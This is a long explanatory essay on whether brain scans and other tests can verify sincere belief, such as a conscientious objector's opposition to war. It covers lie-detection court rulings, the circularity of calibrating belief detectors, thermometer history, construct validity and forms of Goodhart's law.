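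*Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that, in November 2026, the attorney general's chief of staff told the Justice Department's political appointees there was a leaker among them. The leaker had 48 hours to confess, after which the appointees could face lie detector tests. This threat could produce a confession even if the test couldn't detect lies, as long as the leaker believed it could.

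The consequences of failing a polygraph have varied. Officials with knowledge of the matter said that Patel had granted waivers to two FBI officials who did not clear their polygraphs, which let them get high-level security clearances, according to a report carried by Defense One (2025). One source knew of only one waiver in seven years under a previous director. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the acting director failed a polygraph required to see certain classified information. Six career employees involved in the process then lost access to classified information for allegedly giving him false information, according to a letter by Democratic members of Congress Thompson, Himes and Swalwell (2025).

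Waiving a failed test can be reasonable, since innocent people often fail. But an official who can overlook one failure and act on another can use the test to justify a decision already made for other reasons. A fixed rule for what follows a failed test would limit that freedom, though a rule requiring dismissal would also mean dismissing many innocent people.

### What courts have decided

Judges have mostly been more cautious than agencies. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of a blood-pressure test that Marston had given to a murder defendant. The court held that a scientific technique must be generally accepted in its field before a jury can hear about it. Many American courts adopted that standard, and some states still use it.

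The best-known fMRI case is *United States v. Semrau*. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided services in nursing homes, was on trial for health care fraud and wanted to show that he had not meant to cheat. Steven Laken, who ran a lie-detection company called Cephos, scanned him while he answered questions about his billing. One scan covered the billing codes he had used, and Laken judged his answers truthful. A second scan covered separate charges for a particular test and indicated deception. Laken attributed that result to fatigue and scanned him again with shorter questions, and this scan indicated that he was telling the truth.

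The trial court refused to let the jury hear this, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit agreed in September 2012. *fMRI and Lie Detection* (2016), from the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, gives the two rules of evidence involved. One of them, Rule 702, requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, and nobody knew the error rate of fMRI lie detection outside the laboratory. The experiments had mostly used younger people, who lied because researchers told them to and had little to lose. Semrau was in his sixties, and the questions concerned things he had done years earlier.

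Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Semrau's lawyers had arranged the scans without telling the prosecution, so he could have kept quiet about a bad result. Laken also conceded that he could not say whether any particular answer was true, only that Semrau had been truthful overall. The jury had to decide about specific claims for payment, so even a correct impression of overall honesty would have been of limited use.

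Some of these objections would not apply to a conscientious objector. He would be answering questions about what he believes now, and a board could supervise the scan and insist on seeing every result. Otherwise, an insincere applicant with a 10 percent chance of passing each scan could take three privately and, if the results were independent, have a 27 percent chance of at least one favorable result to submit. The error rate would still be unknown, and results from students instructed to lie in an experiment might not apply to a man whose freedom depends on the answer.

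In 2012, a Maryland judge also excluded fMRI evidence from the murder trial of Gary Smith, a former soldier who said that his roommate had shot himself. Smith had undergone a scan to support his account. The judge applied the state's version of the *Frye* standard and found that scientists had not generally accepted the method.

EEG evidence had got further in court. Rissman and colleagues note that an American court admitted P300 results in 2001, and that an Indian court later admitted a test called Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS) in a murder trial. In a BEOS test, the examiner reads out statements about the crime while the suspect sits silently, and software checks the EEG for signs that the suspect remembers taking part. In 2008, a court in Pune convicted a woman of poisoning her former fiancé, relying partly on such a test. Rissman and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed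 experiments describing the method. A suspect who had heard the accusations repeatedly from the police might also respond to them as familiar. Rissman and colleagues' own experiment suggests how hard it is to tell a feeling of familiarity from a real memory.

In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court held that the authorities could not force anyone to undergo brain tests, polygraphs or questioning under the influence of drugs, because doing so would violate the rights against self-incrimination and to personal liberty. The court reasoned that the results conveyed what a person knew, so a compulsory test amounted to compulsory testimony even if the person never spoke. It rejected the state's argument that the tests merely collected physical evidence, like taking a blood sample.

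The court allowed voluntary tests if the person had access to a lawyer and consented before a magistrate. Even then, the results could not serve as evidence, because a person taking the test has no conscious control over the responses. But if a voluntary test led the police to something else, such as a hidden weapon, a court could admit that discovery. Others can examine a weapon for themselves, whether or not the brain test that led to it was accurate. A test of sincere belief would rarely lead to evidence that others can examine in this way.

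## Where the right answers come from

The lack of outside evidence about what people believe makes a test of sincere belief hard to build as well as hard to check. Researchers train software to tell belief from disbelief using examples, so they need to know which examples show belief and which show disbelief. Douglas and colleagues relied on the participants' own answers for this, as did the other researchers who scanned people judging statements.

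### The calibration circle

The problem comes down to a short argument:

1. To build or check a belief detector, researchers need cases in which they already know what someone believes.
2. In people, they know this mainly from sincere reports.
3. The detector will therefore pick up any errors in those reports.
4. Researchers can check it only where they trust the reports, but people want a detector for cases where they don't.

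Suppose participants give 1,000 answers, and 50 of them misstate what the person believes. A device that read belief perfectly would agree with 950 answers, while one that only detected which button the person was about to press would agree with all 1,000. Researchers who scored both devices against the answers would therefore choose the wrong one. If every answer were honest, both devices would score 100 percent, and the researchers could not tell them apart.

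Choosing participants more carefully, as Harris and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because it removes the people whose beliefs are hardest to know.

Sincere reports can be wrong too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 1977 paper in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people usually can't observe the processes behind their own judgments and make up plausible explanations instead. This finding is about why people judge as they do, so it doesn't show that a man can be wrong about whether he opposes war. But the case of Juliet, the professor whose reactions to her students conflict with her stated views, suggests that he could be.

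Scientists who study consciousness have a similar problem, because they usually learn whether someone saw a faint image by asking. *Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science* (Michel, 2017) argues that relying on reports has biased the search for the brain activity that accompanies awareness. When a person sees an image and reports it, a scan records brain activity from both the seeing and the reporting. Reports also shift with incentives. *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures'* (Sandberg and Overgaard, 2025) discusses an experiment by Fahrenfort and colleagues in which punishing people with sounds or lost money changed the criteria they used to rate how clearly they had perceived something.

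The argument has two weak points. Reports are the main evidence of belief but not the only kind, and an instrument can become more accurate than the standard its makers first checked it against.

### Frank and the brain-reading machine

The logician Raymond Smullyan's comic dialogue *An Epistemological Nightmare* (1982) describes a machine that supposedly overcomes this problem. A man named Frank has just recovered from an eye disease that made him see colors wrongly. He visits an "experimental epistemologist", who holds up a book and asks what color it is. Frank has become cautious, so he answers only that it seems red to him. The epistemologist, who has built a machine that scans every nerve cell in Frank's brain, tells him he is wrong. The machine's readings indicate that the book does not seem red to Frank.

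The book is in fact red. Frank retreats to saying that it seems to him that it seems red, then that he believes it is red, then that he believes he believes it. The epistemologist checks his dials and calls each statement false. He adds that Frank holds no false beliefs, since he doesn't believe anything he is saying.

Months later, Frank comes back and asks for evidence that the machine is reliable. The epistemologist says he has plenty, but Frank would need several years to study it. Frank then grants that the machine may measure brain states accurately, but doubts that those states are his beliefs. He suggests that the two of them may mean different things by "believe". The epistemologist points one machine at Frank's brain and another at his own, compares the readings, and says they mean exactly the same thing.

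To show that the machine reads beliefs, someone must compare its readings with what people believe. They can't rely on Frank's word, because that is what the machine contradicts. A second machine would need the same kind of proof, and so would a third, which starts a regress. The epistemologist can't judge for himself whether he finds the evidence convincing, because he consults the machine to learn what he believes. He can't even say whether he is frightened without checking the dials. When he asks how to save his sanity, he is told to stop trusting the machine, but he can't decide whether to trust that advice.

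He recovers by accident, when a few parts of the machine burn out. It indicates one day that he believes some proposition, and a few days later that he doesn't and that he hasn't changed his mind in between. He stops trusting it. He can tell that something is wrong without knowing what he believes, because the readings contradict each other.

Smullyan has a doctor defend the machine's original reading, that Frank did not believe the book was red. The doctor says that the eye disease had left Frank unsure of his own sight, and that someone who believed the book was red would have said "It is red" rather than "It seems red to me." This is the right kind of evidence for overruling someone's account of their own belief, since it doesn't come from the machine and it explains the mistake. But the doctor thought of it after he knew the reading. If the machine had indicated that Frank did believe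 the book was red, the doctor could have defended that reading too, by pointing out that Frank's eyes were healthy again and he was looking straight at the book.

### Can a reading overrule the person?

Frank protests that nobody knows better than he does how things seem to him, a position that philosophers took seriously in the 1960s. Kurt Baier argued that if a perfectly reliable brain recording contradicted a man who said he was in pain, observers could conclude that he was lying but not that he was mistaken, because a mistake about one's own pain was "inconceivable". A draft board could accept this argument, since it mainly wants to catch liars.

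David Armstrong disagreed with Baier about honest mistakes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1963 paper on whether introspective knowledge is "incorrigible" was about the claim that sincere introspective reports logically cannot be mistaken. One of his arguments was that saying "I am in pain now" takes time. By the end of the sentence, the speaker has to remember how they felt at the start, and memory can fail. At most, this argument limits infallibility to a single instant, so a defender of first-person authority could accept it and give up very little.

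In *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, Richard Rorty (1965) imagines a future in which scientists have found the same brain process in everyone who reports pain, and doctors relieve pain only by acting on the brain directly. A man named Jones thinks he has no pain, but an encephalograph, which records brain activity, shows the pain process. Jones isn't lying, because he is watching the instrument himself and wants to know the truth.

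Rorty thinks Jones would first suspect that he doesn't use the word "pain" as other people do. Suppose Jones burns himself and winces, and the instrument shows the pain process, but he thinks he isn't in pain. He still reports pain normally when someone pricks or hits him. Either he hasn't learned that the word covers burns, or burns feel different to him than to others. Rorty argues that people could settle which it is only by adopting a public test for whether someone knows how to use the word. They could then disregard reports from anyone who failed it. Other people could overrule Jones even if he remained infallible about his pains, in the sense that nobody who understood the word could misapply it.

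Rorty's essay covers sensations but not thoughts. Overruling a report of belief should be easier than overruling a report of sensation, because people already overrule reports of belief based on how the person acts. According to *Rorty's Mark of the Mental and His Disappearance Theory*, Rorty later held that people treat sincere reports of thoughts and sensations as beyond correction, and reports of beliefs as almost beyond it. Pauen (2023), in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege*, argues more generally that outside methods can override introspection when the two conflict.

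So a brain device could in principle overrule a person, but Rorty's conditions for this are demanding. In his example, the theory behind the encephalograph has replaced every earlier law about pain, and Jones is a rare exception to it. Rorty says that a sizable number of cases like Jones's would put the theory in trouble. Research on belief has found a brain region whose signal falls a little less, on average, when people accept a statement. If that signal conflicted with a thoughtful applicant's stated belief, the sensible conclusion would be that the signal was wrong.

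Rorty also imagines children learning the word "pain" from a portable encephalograph that murmurs it in their ears whenever the right brain process occurs. "Pain" comes to mean whatever triggers the device. A draft board could make its scanner infallible in the same way, by defining a sincere man as one who passes the scan, but the board would then have given up on finding out whether he objects to war.

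### How thermometers earned trust

Early makers of thermometers faced the same circular problem. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells their story in a 2004 book, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, states the problem in general form. Someone wants to measure a quantity X that they can't observe, so they observe Y instead, such as the height of a column of mercury. To infer X from Y, they need a law, X = f(Y), but they can't test the law without already knowing values of X.

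The choice of law made a practical difference. Makers could mark any thermometer 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, then divide the space between into equal degrees. Thermometers with different liquids disagreed everywhere else:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water to find the best liquid for a thermometer. On his scale water boiled at 80 degrees, so equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should have given a reading of 40. Mercury came closest, at 38.6, while alcohol gave 33.7 and water 19.2. But De Luc assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, and he would have needed a thermometer he could trust to check that. John Dalton objected that mixing experiments were of little use until someone had settled whether the assumption was true.

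In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing whether thermometers were consistent. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5°C and another, made with a different kind of glass, read 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees. Regnault's only assumption about heat was that an object can't have two temperatures at once. Smullyan's epistemologist lost faith in his machine for a similar reason.

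Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, stresses that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals but hadn't proved it correct. Regnault also had to judge when he had varied enough conditions.

Chang calls the larger process epistemic iteration. People begin with a standard they know is imperfect and use it to build something that can correct it. For temperature, the first standard was touch. People noticed that fluids expand when things feel hotter, and built thermoscopes, which show that something is getting warmer or cooler but have no numbered scale. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermoscope shows a single level. People first trusted thermoscopes because they agreed with touch, but came to have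 good reason to believe them when the two disagreed.

A belief detector could be developed the same way, starting with fixed points, which for a thermometer are events that always happen at the same temperature. For belief, they might be statements such as "Paris is in France", which almost nobody has a reason to misreport. Even good fixed points take work to establish. Granados Mateo describes how De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out of some water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Scientists had to specify the pressure and the vessel, and eventually measured the steam instead of the water. The makers of a belief detector would likewise have to find out whether its reading for "Paris is in France" stays the same when the person is tired, bored or frightened.

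The next step would be a version of Regnault's test. Researchers could build several detectors from different statements and different groups of people, then use them all on one new group, without needing to know what anyone in it believed. If one detector classed a man as a pacifist and another did not, at least one of them would be wrong, or he might be a mixed case. Regnault did not have to consider mixed cases because he could assume that air has a single temperature. But if Schwitzgebel is right about Juliet, some people have no single answer to the question of what they believe.

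Agreement between detectors would not be enough, either. Mercury thermometers made from the same glass would have agreed and still been wrong. Similarly, if every detector responded to how familiar a statement was, they would all give the same wrong result for an impostor who had memorized the creed. Researchers would have to vary familiarity, fear and rehearsal, just as Regnault varied the glass.

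The comparison with thermometers is weakest for insincere applicants, the people a draft board most needs to identify. People judge temperature poorly by hand, but they have no motive to get it wrong. Their judgments are also roughly right across the everyday range, which gave thermometer makers plenty of good examples. Testing an insincere applicant is more like measuring a furnace too hot for an ordinary thermometer. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured such temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics proposed other methods. Chang judges that each alternative was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other", as NYU quotes him. Methods that work on different principles are unlikely to make the same mistake. For belief, the equivalent would be a brain measure that agreed with quite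 different evidence about people who had a reason to lie.

### Building trust through predictions

Psychologists call this kind of support for a test "construct validity." In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discussed tests of attributes such as anxiety, for which no observable behavior serves as the right answer. They called these attributes constructs and argued that a construct's meaning comes from a network of laws connecting it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A test gains support when this network correctly predicts patterns in its scores.

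Their example is an imaginary test, X, that is said to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. This could also mean that X measures academic ambition. But the scores also correlate 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, 0.68 with another anxiety scale, and hardly at all with his career aims. No single result proves much, but together the results make ambition an unlikely explanation.

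People can also come to trust a test more than the standard that first supported it. Early users of Alfred Binet's intelligence scale trusted it because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would look for what had hurt the child's schoolwork or misled the teachers.

For a detector of pacifist conviction, the network might include these predictions:

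- People who have volunteered for years with Quaker relief groups score higher on average than people who enlist in the army.
- A week of coaching in pacifist doctrine barely changes a soldier's score.
- Scores fall when people lose their convictions, but not when an examiner frightens them.
- High scorers go on acting like pacifists after nothing depends on it.
- People who later admit that they faked their objection turn out to have scored low at the time.

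The last prediction is the most valuable, because it tests the detector on people whose statements and beliefs differed. A confession may be false too, but a man who confesses ten years later usually has different motives from one facing the draft. The detector should not separate volunteers from soldiers too sharply. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a scale of attitudes toward the church whose makers checked that churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently. A perfect split would have counted against the scale, because some people attend without conviction and some believers stay home.

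Under some conditions, researchers can even estimate a detector's accuracy without ground truth. Suppose they have three measures of conviction for many people: a brain score, a record of later conduct, and ratings by acquaintances. Assume that the measures are related only because each partly reflects conviction, and that their errors are unrelated. Then the correlation between any two measures is the product of their correlations with conviction, and it follows that

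r(brain, conviction) = √[r(brain, conduct) × r(brain, ratings) / r(conduct, ratings)]

If the three correlations on the right are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.40, the brain score correlates √0.18, or about 0.42, with conviction, even though nobody has measured conviction directly. The score would account for 18 percent of the variation in conviction.

This avoids the circularity only if the measures' errors are unrelated. A skilled impostor may deceive his friends, behave like a pacifist for years and rehearse until his brain response changes as well. All three measures would then be wrong about him, and the formula would count their agreement as accuracy. The formula also doesn't show whether the measures are all detecting conviction or something else, such as a gentle temperament.

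If a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl say, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Suppose the Quaker volunteers score no higher than the soldiers. The detector's maker could say that many of the Quakers volunteer for companionship. That might be true, but a maker who always blames the theory will never find out that the device doesn't work. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require new data for every revised theory. They also say that nobody is justified in using a test for "terminal decisions", which would include deciding whether to send a man to war, until the evidence is in.

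Few tests of any kind have met this standard. Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to measure construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are. An unvalidated brain-based detector would not be unusual, but unlike most questionnaires, it could help decide who goes to prison.

### Lies made to order

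In most laboratory studies, researchers know which answers are lies because they told participants when to lie. In *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2005), Kozel and colleagues had each participant take either a watch or a ring, then deny in the scanner that they had taken anything. The researchers developed a scoring method with 30 people and tested it on 31 others. It identified the object taken by 28 of the 31 (90 percent), while guessing would have been right about half the time.

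This design provides ground truth because the researchers knew which object each person had taken, and therefore which denials were false. They also tested the method on new people, which was a stronger check than Douglas and colleagues made. But the experimenters had asked the participants to lie, so the participants weren't betraying anyone's trust, and they didn't have to decide whether to lie or live with having done so. The method might instead have detected the effort of applying a rule such as "deny everything", or the fact that one of the two objects was more familiar.

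Someone who lies to a draft board chooses whether to lie and what to say. He may have started months ago, and may half believe his story by now. He has to convince somebody who is looking for signs of insincerity, and he faces consequences if he fails. Any of these differences from an instructed lie could change his brain response, and an experiment that uses only instructed lies can't measure by how much.

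Letting participants choose their lies is more realistic but can make it harder to know which statements are false. In *Patterns of Neural Activity Associated with Honest and Dishonest Moral Decisions* (2009), Greene and Paxton paid people for correctly predicting coin flips. On some trials, participants kept their prediction to themselves and said afterwards whether they had been right. Somebody who claims 60 correct guesses out of 70 is almost certainly cheating. They would have guessed about 35 correctly by chance, so about 25 of the 60 claims are probably lies. The researchers can't tell which ones.

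The game that Lee and colleagues used in Beijing avoids this, since participants chose whether to lie and the researchers could tell from the payoffs which messages were false. Its results for single lies were barely better than chance. They aren't directly comparable with those of Kozel and colleagues, who judged each person from many answers, but they are a reason not to expect 90 percent accuracy when people lie by choice.

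Both experiments depended on researchers putting the relevant fact into participants' minds, by having them take a ring or showing them payoffs. Researchers can do something similar with a language model by training a belief into it, but they can't create a lifelong objection to war in a volunteer.

The closest substitute might be to ask people about war in an anonymous survey, long before they know about the experiment, and later pay some of the non-pacifists to convince an interviewer that they are pacifists. The right answers would still come from what people said, but from a time when they had nothing to gain. An examiner could also learn how much the readings change when a person tries to make an impression. Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments that compared scores under the directions "tell the truth" and "make yourself look good to an employer". If a test's scores differ widely between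 the two, they are a poor guide to what the person is normally like.

### Hidden awareness in unresponsive patients

The most convincing cases for trusting brain evidence over outward behavior come from hospitals. *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), by Adrian Owen and colleagues, describes a 23-year-old woman who had been unresponsive for five months after a traffic accident. Doctors had found no sign that she was aware of herself or her surroundings. The researchers scanned her brain with fMRI while asking her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. Activity rose in a region involved in planning movement when she was asked to imagine tennis, and in regions that people use to find their way around when she was asked to imagine her house. Healthy volunteers given the same instructions showed the same patterns.

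Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off an automatic response in an unaware patient. Owen and colleagues replied that an automatic response to a word fades quickly, whereas the patient's response lasted about 30 seconds, until they told her to rest. *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (Monti and colleagues, 2010) later described a man diagnosed as vegetative who imagined tennis to answer "yes" and his house to answer "no". His answers to five of six questions about his family matched the facts.

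In 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues published the largest study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, in the New England Journal of Medicine. They used fMRI, EEG or both to test 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands. One instruction was to imagine opening and closing a hand, then stop. According to Mass General Brigham, 60 of the patients, or 25 percent, repeatedly followed the instruction covertly over several minutes. Doing so requires understanding language, remembering the instruction and staying focused on it.

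The researchers also tested 112 patients who did respond visibly to commands. The scans and recordings detected a response in only 43 of them, or 38 percent. Some of the others may have fallen asleep or found the task too tiring. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unaware. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a patient is aware, that the test detects 38 percent of aware patients, and that 5 percent of unaware ones pass by accident. A pass raises the chance that the patient is aware to about 66 percent, while a failure lowers it only to about 14 percent.

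These tests do better than belief detectors partly because the researchers decide what the right answer is. They choose when the patient should imagine moving a hand and when to stop, so they know in advance what pattern the signal should follow. They can try the method on healthy people and on patients who visibly respond, without relying on anyone's account of what they believe.

A positive result is also hard to get by accident. If a test has ten alternating periods of imagining and resting, and an unrelated signal is equally likely to be higher or lower in each, the chance that it matches the instructions in all ten is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Real signals drift, and successive readings resemble each other, so researchers need more careful statistics than this. But the pattern they look for is much more specific than a slightly higher signal for statements a person accepts.

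Finally, the test needs patients to cooperate, and those who are able to cooperate have every reason to. A patient can hide awareness by ignoring the instructions but can't fake it, because anyone who deliberately imagines tennis on cue is aware. By contrast, a man who isn't a pacifist can still think pacifist thoughts whenever an examiner asks him to.

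## What happens when something depends on the signal

A man who isn't a pacifist has little reason to join a pacifist church until membership keeps him out of a war. In the invented example of 100 draft applicants, such churches had 30 sincere members and 4 insincere ones, who had all joined before membership could exempt them. If half of the 30 sincere and 36 insincere nonmembers joined after hearing about the exemption, the churches would have 45 sincere members and 22 insincere ones, and the sincere share would drop from 88 to 67 percent. Since 60 percent of all applicants are sincere, a board would then learn very little from the membership roll.

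The original figures were correct, but they described people who had no reason to change what the clerk was checking. Experiments on belief have the same limitation, because the volunteers who judged statements about eagles and Santa Claus gained nothing by producing a particular brain response. A detector built on their scans might become less accurate once a certain response could keep someone out of the army.

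### Four ways a proxy can fail

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone tries to use it for control. People now often shorten Goodhart's law to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

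Regressional Goodhart can occur even if nobody changes their behavior. A high score on an imperfect measure usually comes partly from a high true value and partly from luck, so a board that picks high scorers also picks lucky ones. Let b be the strength of a person's conviction and e the error in the scan, so that the signal is

s = b + e

Assume that b and e are independent and that both follow bell curves with a mean of zero. The best estimate of b is then some fraction k of the signal. To find k, choose it so that the part of b left unexplained, b − ks, is uncorrelated with s:

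cov(b − ks, s) = var(b) − k[var(b) + var(e)] = 0

Under these assumptions, the unexplained part is also independent of s, so it averages zero whatever the signal is. Solving for k gives the expected conviction of someone with signal s:

E(b | s) = s × var(b) / [var(b) + var(e)]

If conviction and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, so people who score 4 have an average conviction of 2 and an average error of 2. With both variances equal to 1, about one person in 430 scores 4 or more, but about one in 44 has a conviction of 2 or more, so high scorers' convictions are typically less unusual than their scores. This fraction is the measure's reliability. If a scan had a reliability of 0.4, people who scored 4 would have an average conviction of 1.6.

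*Embedded Agency* (2019) says this seems to be the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. If "deeply held" means a conviction of at least 2, a board that knows the two variances can set its cutoff at a score of 4. Half of the people who score exactly 4 will still fall short, because the correction makes the board's expectations accurate but doesn't remove the error.

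The correction also depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this determines whether pushing a measure to extremes is useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form). If one scan in 1,000 malfunctioned and gave a score of about 10 whatever the person believed, malfunctions would account for about 30 percent of the scores above 4, and the people with those scores would have an average conviction of about 1.5. Almost every score above 8 would be a malfunction, so the board would do about as well by choosing people at random. If scans malfunctioned mainly in impostors, perhaps because the impostors fidgeted, a cutoff of 8 would be worse than choosing at random.

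Extremal Goodhart occurs when extreme scores arise under conditions unlike those in which researchers studied the measure. Among students with mild opinions about war, the brain response to "killing is wrong" might grow steadily with conviction, and a researcher might fit a straight line to the results. But if a lifelong Quaker barely reacts to the statement because he finds it obvious, the line would rank him far below a recent convert who reacts strongly. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the line was accurate enough only in the range of opinions it was fitted to.

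The relationship between the signal and belief may also change beyond some point, as when the wind blows harder than an instrument can record. The highest brain scores might come only from people whose blood vessels react unusually strongly. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because it involves a sharp change outside the familiar range. To correct for it, a board would have to test people with extreme convictions rather than collect more data from students.

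In causal Goodhart, people who rely on a measure act in ways that break its link to their goal. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills may build so many that the windmills slow the wind. The Hefei institute, which monitored party members' attention during political lessons, could have raised its readings by making the lessons more entertaining. Even if attention had previously been correlated with loyalty, this would not have made anyone more loyal. An intervention can also weaken the link by acting on a shared cause of the measure and the goal. Suppose time spent studying increased both loyalty and familiarity with doctrine. If the party made everyone study for the same number of hours, the remaining differences in familiarity might mostly reflect differences in memory.

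Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. An impostor who learns that the board's scanner responds to familiar ideas can study pacifism until its ideas are familiar. Manheim and Garrabrant include "cobra effects", in which a reward gives people a new reason to produce the thing being rewarded. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered money for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to kill. *Castles in the Sky?* concluded that uncooperative people can easily use countermeasures successfully against fMRI lie detection.

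The adversarial form is the most serious for a draft board because the error stops being independent of conviction. Suppose that applicants with weaker convictions prepare more, which changes the signal to

s = (1 − c)b + e

where c is how far preparation makes up for missing conviction. If conviction and error vary equally, the correlation between signal and conviction is 0.71 when nobody prepares and 0.45 when c is 0.5. When c is 1, preparation makes up the whole difference and the signal carries no information about conviction. Beyond that, a higher score is evidence of a weaker conviction, and a board that still used the old formula would exempt the wrong people.

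Keeping the method secret might delay this, but an applicant who can't find out how the board judged him can't challenge a mistake. A better precaution would be to measure the detector's accuracy in people who want to pass, and again after the rule has been in force for a few years. Researchers would still have to find out independently which of those people were sincere.

### When people think a machine can read them

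Expecting a test can also make people more candid. An applicant who believes that a scanner will expose him may decide that lying is pointless, even if the scanner doesn't work. Two psychologists turned this idea into a research method.

Jones and Sigall (1971), in *The Bogus Pipeline*, wanted a bodily measure of attitudes but judged the existing ones too crude. A strong skin response to a photograph, for example, doesn't show whether the person likes or dislikes what they see. They decided instead to exploit people's faith in such measures, assuming that "no one wants to be second-guessed by a machine." The experimenter attaches a participant to an impressive apparatus that measures nothing, convinces them that it measures the direction and strength of their feelings, and asks them to predict what it will show. The researchers use that prediction as their measure of the attitude.

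They compare this to an old story about a prince who told suspects that a donkey would bray when the guilty man pulled its tail. Each suspect went in alone and blindfolded. Black powder covered the tail, and the prince accused the one man who came out with clean hands, since only the guilty man would have been afraid to pull the tail.

In the four experiments that Jones and Sigall describe, people attached to the machine seemed much readier to express negative feelings toward Black people and people with physical disabilities. Roese and Jamieson (1993) combined 31 studies in *Twenty years of bogus pipeline research* and found that the method reliably made answers less flattering on average. The effect was larger when participants had to guess the machine's output. Fran Cherry, who used the method, found that some of her participants wouldn't accept afterwards that the machine was a fake.

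But less flattering answers aren't necessarily more honest. Jones and Sigall had no independent measure of what participants felt, so they could not tell whether participants feared exposure, preferred one kind of wrong prediction to another, or were paying more attention to the emotional side of their attitudes. A participant who worried about looking like a liar might have predicted more prejudice than he felt. Zaal, Ongena and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling honest responding*, warn of a "more-is-better" fallacy with another way of asking sensitive questions, because a higher rate of admissions isn't necessarily more accurate. When the psychologist Ostrom criticized the bogus pipeline, Jones and Sigall (1973), in *Where there is ignis, there may be fire*, defended it as valuable in certain settings.

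A draft hearing probably isn't one of those settings. The participants in these experiments mostly risked embarrassment, while an impostor might accept a high risk of exposure to avoid being sent to war. Zaal and colleagues left job interviews and performance reviews out of their survey of methods because people in those situations inherently try to present themselves well, as an applicant before a draft board does. The machine also gives a self-deceived applicant no reason to change his answer, because he doesn't think he is lying.

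The fear would also fade with use. After a few impostors had passed and told their friends, the machine would no longer deter anyone, while conscientious applicants might keep admitting every doubt. The board would then hear more doubts from sincere men than from impostors.

### How being watched affects the signal

Knowing about a test can change a person's physical response as well as what they say. In one kind of laboratory experiment, a person secretly picks a card, and the examiner looks for the card that produces the largest bodily reaction. According to *On the Detection of Deception*, changing the consequences of deception, or the kind of answer the person has to give, greatly changes how often the chosen card stands out. An accuracy figure from a test with no stakes may therefore be too high or too low for a real interrogation.

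Benjamin Turner and colleagues looked for a similar effect in brain scans. They gave every participant several scans of the same type and changed only how they described them. They called some scans anatomical, implying that these showed only the brain's structure, and said that others measured brain activity. Before the last scans, they said that the scanner could follow people's thoughts, including embarrassing ones. In *Recording brain activity can function as an implied social presence*, they report that telling people about this supposed ability was enough to change functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. The changes involved networks associated with controlling attention and thinking about oneself and other people.

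Discover praised the design but found the result hard to interpret. The study had 21 participants, and neither the "brain activity" scans nor the "mind reading" scans differed significantly from the ones labeled anatomical. The significant differences were between the "brain activity" and "mind reading" scans, and the "mind reading" scans always came second, so people may just have been tired.

*Awareness of Observation Affects Resting State Brain Activity* (Li, 2014), a master's thesis from the same laboratory, seems to describe an earlier version of the work. A researcher told 29 students that the equipment could read minds in real time and that previous participants had often had sexual or otherwise embarrassing thoughts. While resting in the scanner, the students showed less activity in the medial prefrontal cortex when they believed they were having a mind-reading scan than when they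 believed the scan was anatomical. This area contains the ventromedial region, where the belief signal occurs, but the two effects may not overlap. Brain activity also differed between two scans with the same mind-reading description, and seven students either hadn't understood the difference between the two types of scan or had it backwards.

The evidence that being watched alters a scan is therefore suggestive but weak. A larger study that varied the order of the descriptions could settle the question fairly cheaply. If the effect is real, a draft board couldn't avoid it with better engineering, because applicants can't consent to a scan without knowing what it is for.

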